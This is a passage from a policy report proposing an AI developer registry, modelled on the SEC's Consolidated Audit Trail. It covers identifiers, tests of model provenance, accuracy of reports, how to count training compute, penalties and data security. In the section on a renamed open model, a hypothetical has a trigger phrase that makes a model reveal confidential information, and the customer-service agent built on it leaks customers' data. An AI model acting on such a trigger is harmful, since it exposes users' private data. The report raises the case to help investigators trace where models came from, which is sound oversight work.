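An AI registry would need to connect a developer to its training runs, a training run to the model it produced, and the model to later versions and to the products that use it. Those products include agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. No country has a set of identifiers that makes all these connections, but most of the individual identifiers exist.

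| What to identify | Possible identifier | Who would assign it | How the link could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal Entity Identifier | Existing LEI issuers | Developer uses an undisclosed affiliate |
| Training run | Run number, reported by the developer and its cloud companies | Registry | Developer registers one run as two |
| Released version | Hash (a code computed from the weights) | Developer | Somebody changes the weights |
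| Fine-tuned version | Its own hash and its parent's | Whoever fine-tunes it | They leave out the parent |
| Deployed agent | Agent number and model version | Deployer | Agent hands work to another agent without a shared number |

The developer is the easiest to identify. More than two million companies and other organizations already have an LEI, and the LEI database records many companies' parents. The registry would not need anything like the CCID's secrecy, since the names of AI companies are public. Timing would also be simpler, because training runs last weeks or months and a registry could manage with dates.

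The run number would work like the route number in the stock order example. If a developer splits a run between two cloud companies and both report the same run number, the registry can add the amounts and see whether the total exceeds the threshold. A dishonest developer might register the run as two separate runs, but both reports would contain its LEI, and officials could ask what became of the first model.

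Hashes are less useful for models than for people. The CCID works because a customer's taxpayer number is the same at every broker. A model's weights change whenever someone fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use) or rounds the numbers to save memory, and any change produces a completely different hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not whether two different models are related. Outsiders also can't compute a hash for a model whose weights are private. The developer would have to report it, along with any change to the model behind a product that keeps the same name.

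Most recent work on AI identifiers concerns agents. In February 2026 a NIST center asked for comments on how companies could use existing identity standards to recognize agents and control what they do. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, found in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing methods work fairly well for agents inside one company but much less well when agents act across several companies or pass tasks to other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed three digital credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one that shows what the user has allowed the agent to do.

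These proposals would help a website decide whether to let an agent in, but an investigator would also need to know which model the agent runs on. Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues came closer to providing this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with information about the system attached. They thought these identifiers were most justified for systems that could do a lot of harm, for example by making payments.

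A central record of every chat session would be enormous and would expose what people do with AI. It would be better for the registry to keep identifiers for developers, runs and released versions, while deployers keep records of their agents and provide them on request, as brokers do with blue sheets. When one agent passes a task to another, both could record the same number for the handover, as brokers A and B both report route R-2.

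### A renamed open model

The chain of records is most likely to break when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a company registers a model, P, and releases it for anyone to download. Somebody fine-tunes P, renames it Q, and posts it without mentioning P. A retailer uses Q in a customer service agent. Researchers later find that a certain phrase makes P reveal confidential information, and Q has the same fault. The registry can tell P's developer and everyone known to use P, but it has no reason to contact the retailer. If the retailer's agent leaks customers' data before researchers find the fault, investigators can trace the agent to Q but not to P.

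Something similar happened in 2024, although without the harm. A small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and users noticed that its code closely resembled that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers then showed that both models could read ancient characters on a set of bamboo strips and made similar mistakes. The training images of those strips had never been public. Members of the Llama3-V team apologized and withdrew the model. The connection was found because the original model had an unusual skill and somebody thought to test for it.

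The simplest remedy is to require anyone who fine-tunes a model to name its parent. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already has a field for this. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg reconstructed family trees from information on 1.86 million models on the site. A registry should allow more than one parent, because developers sometimes merge the weights of several models, much as a broker combines several customers' orders. But people fill in the Hugging Face field themselves, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it blank.

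Technical tests can find some of the missing parent models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) compares two models' weights to determine whether the models began from the same training run. One version of the test works even if someone has rearranged the weights to hide the connection. For models with private weights, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only the models' answers. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, this test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct.

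The test is good enough to give investigators a lead, but imposing a penalty based on it alone would be risky. In a large registry, nearly all pairs of models are unrelated, so a higher share of reported matches would probably be false than in the experiment. Frontier models are also far larger than the models tested. In addition, a model trained only on another model's answers shares none of that model's weights.

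A registry could discourage concealment by also giving deployers a duty, as the large trader rule does with brokers. A business that uses a model for sensitive work would have to record the model's registered parent or the supplier's statement that the model has none. The retailer would then have had to ask where Q came from before using it, and a supplier who lied would have left a false statement on file.

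## Keeping the reports accurate

A registry that accepts false or careless filings misleads investigators. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) checks every report automatically, mostly by comparing it with another firm's report of the same event.

### How the audit trail checks a report

A broker that handles an order on Monday must report it by 8 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, first checks each record on its own for the right format, data type and internal consistency. It rejects any record that fails, and the firm must fix and resend it. FINRA CAT then tries to link the remaining records to those from the same firm, other brokers and the exchanges. Firms get error notices by noon on Tuesday and have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections, according to the SEC.

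The linking checks find errors only when they make records disagree. Mismatched route numbers break a link and trigger an error notice, but if a broker reports an order under another customer's account number, every link can still work. To catch mistakes like that, FINRA expects firms to compare a sample of their CAT reports with their own order records. It has found firms that skipped the comparison, checked too few reports, or left out some of their trading desks. Others failed to correct wrong data because they had received no error notice.

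A record that arrives after the deadline counts as an error even if it is accurate, and correcting it later doesn't change that. On February 17, 2026, brokers' stock and options reports contained about 1.3 billion errors, more than 99 percent of them late records, according to FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). Corrections that week repaired nearly all the failed links between brokers in stocks, cutting the failure rate on the receiving side from 1.11 percent to 0.02 percent, but the overall error rate for stocks fell only from 0.89 percent to 0.76 percent. On February 19, brokers made only 5.4 million errors in stocks, so a single day's rate is a poor measure of how careful firms are.

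The SEC temporarily excused the system from reprocessing corrections that arrived more than five trading days after the event, and in May 2023 it extended the exemption to January 2025, according to the CAT NMS Plan's website. The exchanges and FINRA have since suggested a cheaper timetable with only two rounds of error notices. Firms could still send later corrections, but nobody would tell them whether the corrections had worked. Brokers objected that they would have less time to review their data and that accuracy would suffer.

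### Error rates since the launch

The exchanges and FINRA initially allowed an error rate of 5 percent before corrections, and expected almost no errors to remain afterwards. They chose the figure partly because many firms had never reported to an audit trail. They also knew that the older Order Audit Trail System (OATS) had begun badly, rejecting 23 percent of the records that firms sent in 1999, according to the SEC (2020). FINRA thought 5 percent alone was too weak a test for replacing OATS, so it also required an error rate of no more than 2 percent after corrections, averaged over at least 180 days, in each of five categories.

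The CAT passed easily, rejecting only 0.03 percent of records before correction from October 2020 to April 2021, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2021). Among the order links, those between brokers failed most often before correction, at 0.92 percent, but only 0.16 percent failed after it. The overall error rate after correction was 1.01 percent, about the same as for OATS. The CAT probably started so much better than OATS had because many firms had spent two decades learning to report to OATS.

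Rates in 2026 have been lower, as the monthly figures in FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) and its April and July editions show:

| Period | Stocks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to April 2021, after correction | 1.01% | Not measured |
| March 2026 | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June 2026 | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July 2026 | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

The July rate for stocks is about an eleventh of the early one, but the comparison is rough because FINRA CAT now divides compliance errors by records processed, and FINRA may have calculated its 2021 figure differently. Brokers sent roughly 80 billion stock records a day in early 2026, so even a 0.09 percent error rate would mean about 70 million errors a day. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one.

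### Fines for faulty reports

Blue sheets have no such routine comparison. A broker answers a request from its own records, and a programming mistake can spoil every answer for years. SEC announcements reprinted by the blog BrokeAndBroker describe six such cases:

| Broker-dealer | Announced | Penalty | Faulty or missing records | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities | December 2018 | Over $6 million, with the next two | Nearly 80 million | Several years |
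| MUFG Securities Americas | December 2018 | See above | About 650,000 | Several years |
| Natixis Securities Americas | December 2018 | See above | About 150,000 | Several years |
| Stifel, Nicolaus | September 2019 | $2.7 million | About 11.2 million | Several years |
| BMO Capital Markets | September 2019 | $1.95 million | About 5.4 million | Several years |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | April 2020 | $3.2 million | About 35 million | Almost five years |

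Most of the errors came from faulty code. The three firms in the 2018 cases had, among other things, failed to adjust trade times for time zones and left out the broker on the other side of the trade. The SEC said the firms had not detected the coding errors, but did not say who eventually did. In an earlier case, Citigroup found the mistake itself but waited nine months to tell the SEC. It paid $7 million in 2016 for that delay and because its software had omitted 26,810 trades from blue sheet answers over 15 years.

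The fines bear little relation to the number of bad records. Cantor paid about 9 cents per bad record and BMO about 36 cents. None of the six firms had an adequate process for checking its answers, and the SEC seems to have fined them mainly for that. Such a fine gives a firm a reason to test its software, which probably helps investigators more than repairing old records does.

Automatic checks do not remove the need for fines. In a case under OATS, which sent error notices, one firm submitted more than 1.5 billion inaccurate order events, according to Mondaq's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for OATS Reporting Violations*. It also left more than 3 million rejected records unrepaired, so it had been notified of at least some of its mistakes. FINRA has found the same failure to repair records under the CAT, where some firms miss the Thursday deadline in the example above. FINRA's 2026 summary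 of those findings does not name the firms or give record counts or fines.

### The dispute over port-level settings

Whether some reports were accurate depended on whose interpretation of the rule one accepted. A broker connects to an exchange through a port, a dedicated electronic connection. The broker can attach an instruction to each order, or have the exchange set the instruction on the port so that it applies to every order that arrives there. One such setting stops the exchange from passing an order to another exchange, and another stops a firm from trading with itself.

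The CAT rule requires both the sender and the receiver to report an order's "material terms", including "any special handling instructions." The SEC reads this to include instructions set on the port. The exchanges and brokers disagreed because the sender's message doesn't contain these instructions and the sender may have no record of them for that order. The SEC first granted temporary relief in December 2020. In November 2023 it excused brokers from reporting six settings on exchange ports, provided the exchanges reported them.

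The exchanges also had to publish a guide to their codes, which shows how easily definitions can conflict. In the codes brokers use for the CAT, DNR means "do not reduce" and DNRT means "do not route". But DNR means "do not route" at the exchange operators Cboe and IEX, according to FINRA CAT's *Mapping of Exempted Port-Level Settings* (2024). Nasdaq's three stock exchanges each use a different code for that instruction.

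The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (January 2026) excused senders from reporting any port-level setting, wherever the port was. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, had pointed out that receivers already reported all the settings. Senders would have to collect the data from every firm they sent orders to, then send the CAT a copy of what it already had. The SEC answered that two reports can expose a misunderstanding. For example, a broker might believe its port applied an instruction to adjust an order's price when the exchange had never switched it on. But the SEC concluded that this benefit did not justify the cost.

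The result is sensible, although it took more than five years and left the rule's meaning unsettled. A second report is useful when the second firm has its own knowledge of the event. If it has to ask the first firm what to write, the two reports will match whether or not they are true.

### What an AI registry could check

The same principle separates the parts of an AI filing that a government could verify from those it would have to take on trust.

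| Field | Possible second source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Sales records, site visits | Resellers; chips moved later |
| Size of a data center | Electricity records, satellite images | Neither shows what the chips are doing |
| Rented computing | Cloud bills | No bill if the developer owns the chips |
| Training compute | Chip-hours, for a rough check | Depends on efficiency and counting rules |
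| Safety test results | A repeat of the test by outsiders | They need the same model and settings |
| Internal use | Employees, company logs | The developer controls the logs |

A registry can check a developer's compute figure against the chip-hours used. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Dividing the model's 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. This is roughly a third of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are believable. If the result had been above the peak, at least one of the figures would have been wrong. But DeepSeek supplied both figures, so the calculation shows only that they are consistent. A bill from an independent cloud company would be better evidence.

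Electricity use provides a cruder check. An H100 chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a 10^26-operation run that takes 70 million chip-hours would use around 100 million kilowatt-hours. A site that used a tenth of that almost certainly didn't host the whole run on H100s, but a site that used twice as much may have used the electricity to answer customers' questions. Physical records are therefore more useful for clearing a developer who reports a small run than for proving that a developer has hidden a large one.

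Test results are harder to check because a developer can test one version and release another. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. That ranking was for an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta had released ranked far lower when LMArena added it. People could discover this because Meta had published the weights. For a model with unpublished weights, the registry could require the developer to submit a hash of the tested version and let an outside tester repeat a few of the tests.

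Outsiders cannot easily confirm what a company reports about internal use. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and that protection may be the best available check. A registry should mark the fields on internal use as unverified so officials don't give them the same weight as a chip count backed by a sales record.

### What counts as training compute

Two honest developers could do the same work and report different amounts of compute. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on its final pretraining run and 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Before that, a model with 500 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data. At two operations per parameter for each token, this took 1 × 10^25 operations. The developer also abandoned an earlier run after 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

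| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Also reinforcement learning | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Also synthetic data | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Also the failed run | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The highest total is 50% larger than the lowest, and only the highest crosses the American threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications but not synthetic data, so a developer there could reasonably report either 8 or 9 × 10^25. Whether to count failed runs is a matter of judgment. If the developer resumed from a saved copy, the computation up to that copy helped produce the final model and should count. Computation that the developer discarded appears on the cloud bill but did not contribute to the final model.

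Even the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token depends on a convention about whether to count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often have the chips repeat part of a calculation instead of storing the result. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the hardware's operations from six to about eight, a third more, without changing the finished model. The European Commission's guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30 percent, which is realistic but allows disputes over models close to a threshold.

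A registry could avoid much of this trouble by asking for each component separately, along with chip-hours, and adding up the components itself. Officials could then change the counting rule without asking every developer to recalculate. They could also see whether two companies' totals measured the same thing, something the SEC could not assume about port-level settings.

### Penalties under the AI laws

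The three main AI laws differ greatly in what a false or missing filing can cost:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

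For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, so a careless compute estimate could be punishable. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban might not cover a wrong compute figure at all.

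The American maximum fines are small for companies this size. Cantor's blue sheet fine alone was more than three times California's limit for one violation. They may be enough for paperwork errors, but they would hardly deter a developer that had a valuable model to launch and wanted to hide something. A better scheme would let developers correct honest mistakes without a fine by a fixed date after notice, as the CAT does, and keep large fines for those who ignore the notice or lie.

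No regulator appears to have fined a developer for a false or missing filing under any of these laws. The Commission's power to fine model providers began only in August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group based its accusation on a comparison of the framework with the model's safety report, both published by OpenAI.

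## Personal data, trade secrets and the security of a central store

The more complete and accurate a central database is, the more valuable it is to a thief. The SEC originally wanted the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to identify the customer behind every order. Between 2020 and 2026, the SEC removed nearly all the identifying customer information from the CAT, so regulators now have to ask brokers which customer made a trade.

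### How the SEC removed customers' names

Under the plan that the SEC approved in 2016, brokers had to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, along with the account number. The CAT would store these details apart from its trading records, and regulators would combine the two only when they needed to identify someone. The SEC then cut the list three times:

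| Date | What brokers no longer had to report | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security numbers, full birth dates, account numbers | Names, addresses, birth years |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals | The same details for foreigners, and companies' names, addresses and taxpayer numbers |
| January 2026 | The remaining names, addresses, birth years and company taxpayer numbers | Coded identifiers, account type, the customer's role |

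Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, writes in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors* that routine collection began in 2022. Social Security numbers should never have entered the CAT, because the first cut to the required data had removed them two years earlier. Names and addresses did enter it, and the exemption of February 2025 only allowed brokers to stop sending them. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) ended the requirement to report them for any customer and directed the exchanges and FINRA to arrange for the deletion of the data already collected. In April 2026 the exchanges and FINRA were still making the changes.

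Companies' taxpayer numbers were dropped from the CAT partly because they have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, and a broker might enter a person's number by mistake. About 4.2 million US companies and other organizations had accounts in the CAT, but fewer than 1 percent had a Legal Entity Identifier. Without taxpayer numbers, regulators have to rely on the coded CAT Customer ID (CCID) for nearly all of them.

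The CAT still holds some personal data. The isolated part that assigns CCIDs keeps a scrambled version of each Social Security number, which a thief could unscramble. The Financial Information Forum asked the operator to delete the scrambled numbers. The exchanges and FINRA replied that the system could not then match a returning customer to an existing CCID, and would issue a new one every time. The SEC sided with them, noting that only a few of the operator's staff can get temporary access. A CCID reveals nothing by itself, but the New York Stock Exchange's group of exchanges went too far when it told the SEC that CCIDs pose no privacy risk, because the system that creates them stores the scrambled numbers.

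A future SEC could also bring the names back by approving another amendment. In a February 2026 letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026), three members of Congress therefore recommended that the SEC consider writing the limits into a rule, which would be harder to reverse.

### The risk of a breach

Brokers had complained for years about the danger of a single large store. Kenneth Bentsen (2019), in *CAT*, wrote as president of SIFMA, the main trade association for US broker-dealers, that the system would cover more than 100 million accounts. As many as 3,000 people at 24 exchanges and other self-regulatory organizations would have access. He objected most to letting each organization download the data in bulk to its own computers, because a thief would then need to break into only the least secure of them. SIFMA wanted all analysis to take place inside the CAT, and only the SEC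 and FINRA to have access to the whole database.

Bentsen also complained that the exchanges and FINRA wanted to limit their liability to $500, and would not let brokers begin testing until they had signed away any claims. After brokers challenged these terms, the exchanges and FINRA dropped them in 2020 and asked the SEC to approve a liability cap instead. The SEC refused in October 2021. SIFMA had an interest in keeping its members from paying for a breach, but its argument was reasonable, because an organization that controls a database's security and pays nothing when that security fails has less reason to spend money on it.

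In August 2020 the SEC proposed requiring regulators to do most of their analysis in secure workspaces, and limiting downloads through the ordinary search tool to 200,000 records at a time. The SEC never adopted the proposal, but FINRA set up a secure workspace anyway, with software that tags and monitors the data.

The brokers had a good argument against a central store because the SEC itself had been hacked. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file their reports, using a weakness in the software for test filings. Some companies had submitted real earnings announcements as test filings before publishing them. The SEC detected the intrusion that year but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen documents. It told the public that September. In 2019 it sued a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders, alleging that they had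 made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of 157 earnings announcements. The hackers had also obtained the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people.

In a smaller failure in January 2024, someone hijacked a phone number linked to the SEC's account on X and used the account to announce, falsely, that the SEC had approved bitcoin funds. The account had lacked two-factor authentication for about six months because staff had asked X to turn it off when they had trouble logging in. The incident involved no confidential filings.

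No breach of the CAT itself appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but the EDGAR case shows that an agency can know about an intrusion for months before it understands what the intruders took.

### The objection to watching everyone

Better security would not satisfy people who think the government should not collect these records at all. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2019 article, *This CAT Is a Dangerous Dog*, that the government should not monitor every investor's trades to catch the few who break the law. An investor who buys shares for retirement has given nobody a reason to investigate, but the CAT still records the purchase.

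Two investors and a conservative policy group made a similar argument in a federal court in Texas in April 2024. Their suit, now called *Davidson v. Atkins*, claims that Congress never authorized the CAT and that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. According to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*, the SEC asked the court in June 2025 to pause the case because changes to the CAT might make it moot. In February 2026 the court extended the pause to July 15. It does not appear to have ruled on the constitutional claims since.

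The outcome would be hard to predict. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their bank keeps on them, which helps the SEC. But in 2018 it held that police generally need a warrant for records of where someone's phone has been, even though a phone company holds them, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. A complete history of someone's investments falls somewhere between bank records and location records. Removing names strengthens the SEC's case, but it doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, because officials can still find out who a customer is.

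SIFMA pointed out that a request about one trade could expose a person's other trading. Suppose a regulator asks a broker for the name behind a suspicious trade, and the trade turns out to be innocent. The regulator now knows that person's CCID and could use it to look up everything else the person has traded, at any broker, in the roughly five years of records that the CAT keeps. It could also go on watching the person's trades indefinitely. The SEC answered that the CAT's rules on access and logging are reasonably designed to prevent such misuse. But it evidently still considered the question open three months later, when it asked the public in its April concept release how to stop an official from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

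Professional traders need to keep their orders secret, because anyone who could study a firm's orders, including the ones it canceled, might work out its strategy. Some organizations with access to the CAT are exchanges that compete with brokers for business. The rules forbid them to use CAT data commercially, except for data they reported themselves. Removing names probably gives the largest trading firms little protection, because a specialist could recognize them from the size and pattern of their trading.

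### Finding a name without a central list

SEC officials used to defend the collection of personal data on practical grounds. In WatersTechnology's *SEC attorney defends personal information in the Cat*, Hugh Beck, an adviser to the SEC's acting chair in early 2021, said that regulators needed the data to do detailed analysis and spot financial crime. If the names are already in the database, an investigator can identify a suspect in minutes without anyone outside the government learning of the investigation.

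Cook replied to both points from FINRA's experience. He said that asking brokers takes a little longer but would not seriously delay most investigations. Brokers routinely keep such requests confidential, and tipping off suspects had not been a significant problem. He concluded that the rare cases in which speed matters did not justify a list of millions of people. FINRA is one of the heaviest users of the data, which makes its willingness to give up the names fairly persuasive.

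Regulators don't always need a trader's name to act, even in an urgent case. In February 2013 the SEC noticed that somebody had bought options in the food company H.J. Heinz just before Heinz announced its sale. The day after the announcement, in a lawsuit against "unknown traders", the SEC got a court to freeze the Swiss account behind the trades. At first it needed only the account and the firm that held it, and it identified the two Brazilian brothers responsible later.

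To identify a customer now, a regulator goes through these steps:

1. Staff find suspicious trades in the CAT and note the customer's CCID.
2. They search for that CCID and get the Firm Designated ID (FDID) of each of the customer's accounts.
3. They send each broker a request, often by email, for the customer details that belong to its FDIDs.
4. Each broker looks up the accounts in its own records and sends back the names and other details.
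5. Staff attach the names to the trading history. If the customer is a foreign bank that trades for its clients, they have to ask the bank as well.

The alternative is a blue sheet request, which brokers normally answer within 10 business days. These requests work poorly with the CAT because the blue sheet form has no field for an FDID. Staff have to ask for all trades in a stock on certain dates, then find the right one by comparing details such as time, price and number of shares.

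Blue sheets also expose far more people than a request for two specific accounts, which would reveal only the customers under investigation. A broker's answer covers everyone who traded the stock through that broker in the period requested, and the Financial Information Forum told the SEC that a single answer could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. The group knew of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt the numbers in storage. Removing personal data from the CAT therefore protects investors less than it seems to if investigators then rely more on blue sheets.

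Nearly everyone involved wants a new request-and-response system, in which firms keep identity data and hand it over only when a regulator asks about specific accounts. An investigator would enter an FDID, and the broker's computer could return the name automatically in a standard format. Brokers already have most of the software because they built it to send the same details to the CAT.

SIFMA and FINRA disagree about where to put the system. SIFMA suggested sending requests through the CAT's operator and returning encrypted answers to the CAT's secure environment. In its June 2026 letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) preferred a separate system alongside the CAT, so that names and trades would be combined only in particular cases. FINRA's design seems safer because a thief who broke into one system would not get the contents of the other. But each regulator would still accumulate files containing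 both names and trades. The Financial Information Forum suggested that regulators delete personal data when an investigation ends, which would reduce that risk if somebody checks that they do it. In June FINRA was still preparing to consult the industry on the design.

### Regulation AT and the source code of trading firms

The futures regulator, the CFTC, tried to get access to a different kind of secret. In November 2015 its three commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have applied to firms whose software decides when and how to trade. Firms that traded for themselves through a direct connection to an exchange would have had to register if they weren't already registered. The CFTC expected the rule to cover about 420 firms, including around 100 new registrants. The covered firms would have had to set limits on their software's orders, test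 the software before using it, and report every year on their compliance.

Firms would also have had to keep their source code, with a record of every change, for five years. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected it on request, like any other business record, without a subpoena. The CFTC argued that it might need the code to find out why an algorithm had disrupted a market.

Trading firms objected strongly because a competitor who read their code could copy their strategies or trade against them. A firm can ask a court to block or narrow a subpoena before handing anything over, but it breaks the rules as soon as it refuses to produce a required record. The firms also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe. Earlier in 2015, the federal government's personnel office had revealed that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people.

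In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. To obtain source code, staff would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand approved by the commissioners. The rule would cover only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which cut the expected number of firms to about 120. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against it, mainly because a special call still gave the code's owner no chance to go to court first. He became acting chairman in January 2017, and the CFTC never held a final vote. It withdrew the proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three general principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The principles do not require firms to register or give the CFTC access to source code.

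The proposal also failed for reasons other than the demand for source code. Firms disliked the detailed rules on testing and order limits, many of which repeated what exchanges and brokers already required, and the 2016 election brought in leaders who favored lighter regulation. But the demand for source code came to symbolize the whole proposal, and the CFTC gave up a useful register along with it. The agency could already subpoena code once it had opened a formal investigation, so the new power would mostly have allowed routine inspections. That had some value, but probably less than a list of the firms behind much of the trading in futures.

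### Where to keep each part of an AI registry's data

A registry of frontier AI developers raises fewer privacy problems than the CAT because it covers a small number of companies rather than millions of individuals. Its main risks are the theft of trade secrets and of information that would help someone misuse a model or attack a data center.

The government should hold whatever officials need to notice a problem or respond to an emergency. Records that they would need only once they have a specific question can stay with the developer, as customers' names stay with brokers, if the law requires the developer to preserve them. The public should get enough to check what companies say about themselves. On that basis, the data could be divided as follows:

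| Information | Held by the government | Kept by the developer for inspection | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, owners, 24-hour contact | Corporate records | Name and main owners |
| Model weights | A hash of each released version | The weights | Only if the developer releases them |
| Training compute | Total and components | Logs and cloud bills | Whether the model is above the threshold |
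| Clusters | Address, owner, number and type of chips | Network design, guard schedules | Owner and general location |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests used, dates, main results | Prompts, transcripts, detailed methods | Summary of results |
| Security of the weights | Outside auditor's conclusions | Full audit, known weaknesses | General description |

Model weights are the clearest example of data that should stay with the developer. A thief who stole them could run the model without paying for its training and could remove its safeguards. A registry that collected every developer's weights would be among the most valuable targets in the world. Officials would also have little use for the copies, because they can test a model through the developer's own systems. An inspector at the developer's site can confirm which version is being tested by comparing the hash of its weights with the one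 in the registry.

The European Union has gone further than Regulation AT would have. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. It doesn't need a court order first, though the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A similar power in the United States would probably meet the same opposition as Regulation AT did. A registry bill would have a better chance of passing if it left inspection of weights and code to a separate law, with a right to go to court except in an emergency.

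The location of a large cluster is hard to keep secret, because a data center that uses as much electricity as a city is visible from space and local officials have usually held hearings about it. The government needs the address and the number of chips to compare them with sales records, send inspectors and protect the site. But a file that combined every large cluster's location with its security weaknesses would be very useful to a spy or saboteur, so the details of how a site is protected should stay at the site.

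Test results need to be split more carefully. If a test finds that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the government should know promptly, and the public has a good claim to know that the developer found a serious risk. Only a small group needs the prompts that produced the dangerous answers. California's SB 53 is a sensible model for public disclosure. It lets developers black out trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but requires them to explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

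A developer that keeps its own records could change them before an inspector arrives. A registry can guard against this by collecting a hash of the full test report when the developer files its summary. If officials later ask for the report, they can recompute the hash to see whether anyone has altered the file. Unlike a nine-digit Social Security number, a long report can't be guessed by trying every possibility, so the hash would not reveal its contents. However, the hash would not show whether the report was honest in the first place.

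The CAT's fallback allows ten business days for an answer. That may be acceptable for a trade that has already happened, but not if somebody has stolen a model's weights or is using a released model in an attack. An AI registry should have a short deadline for emergencies, and the developer's contact should be someone who can reach the records at night.

### Public-records law

A regulation that promises confidentiality may not be enough to keep records private, because the Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. One exemption protects confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to use by ruling that information qualifies if a company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it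 substantial competitive harm.

That exemption would cover most of a developer's secrets, but it is less suited to dangerous information. Suppose a university tests a model that anyone can download and sends the registry a method for getting weapons advice from it. The method might not be any company's trade secret. The government could classify it in some cases, but then many of the researchers who could help fix the problem would lose access. It would be better for the law creating the registry to list the fields exempt from disclosure. SB 53 does this at the state level for incident reports and for summaries of the risks from internal use. The list should be short, because exempting the entire registry would also hide whether companies file on time and whether the agency reads what they send.

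Records that stay with a developer are generally not agency records, so the public cannot request them from the government. This is another advantage of a request-and-response system, but it also makes the system harder to scrutinize. The agency could publish the number of requests it makes and developers' response times without revealing any secrets.

Similar questions may soon arise about the CAT. FINRA reports that other government agencies and parties to private lawsuits can already ask any of the exchanges for CAT data. It wants the SEC to own the data and handle these requests. According to Legis1, the SEC's November 2026 proposal would give it ownership of the system, and the public has until January 25, 2027 to comment. If the proposal is adopted, the SEC would receive Freedom of Information Act requests for the data and would have to decide which exemptions protect investors and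 trading firms.

An AI registry could repeat the CAT's privacy problem if it grew to include ordinary users. Reports on everyone who rents a few chips, or copies of people's conversations with chatbots, would reveal a great deal about people not suspected of wrongdoing. FINRA suggested in 2011 that the CAT begin by collecting customer information only for large traders, and add small investors later if the benefits justified it. The SEC chose to cover everyone, and then spent years removing the data. A registry of AI compute can avoid this by setting its reporting threshold high enough to exclude individuals and small businesses from the start.

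## Why the audit trail took until 2024, and who should run a registry

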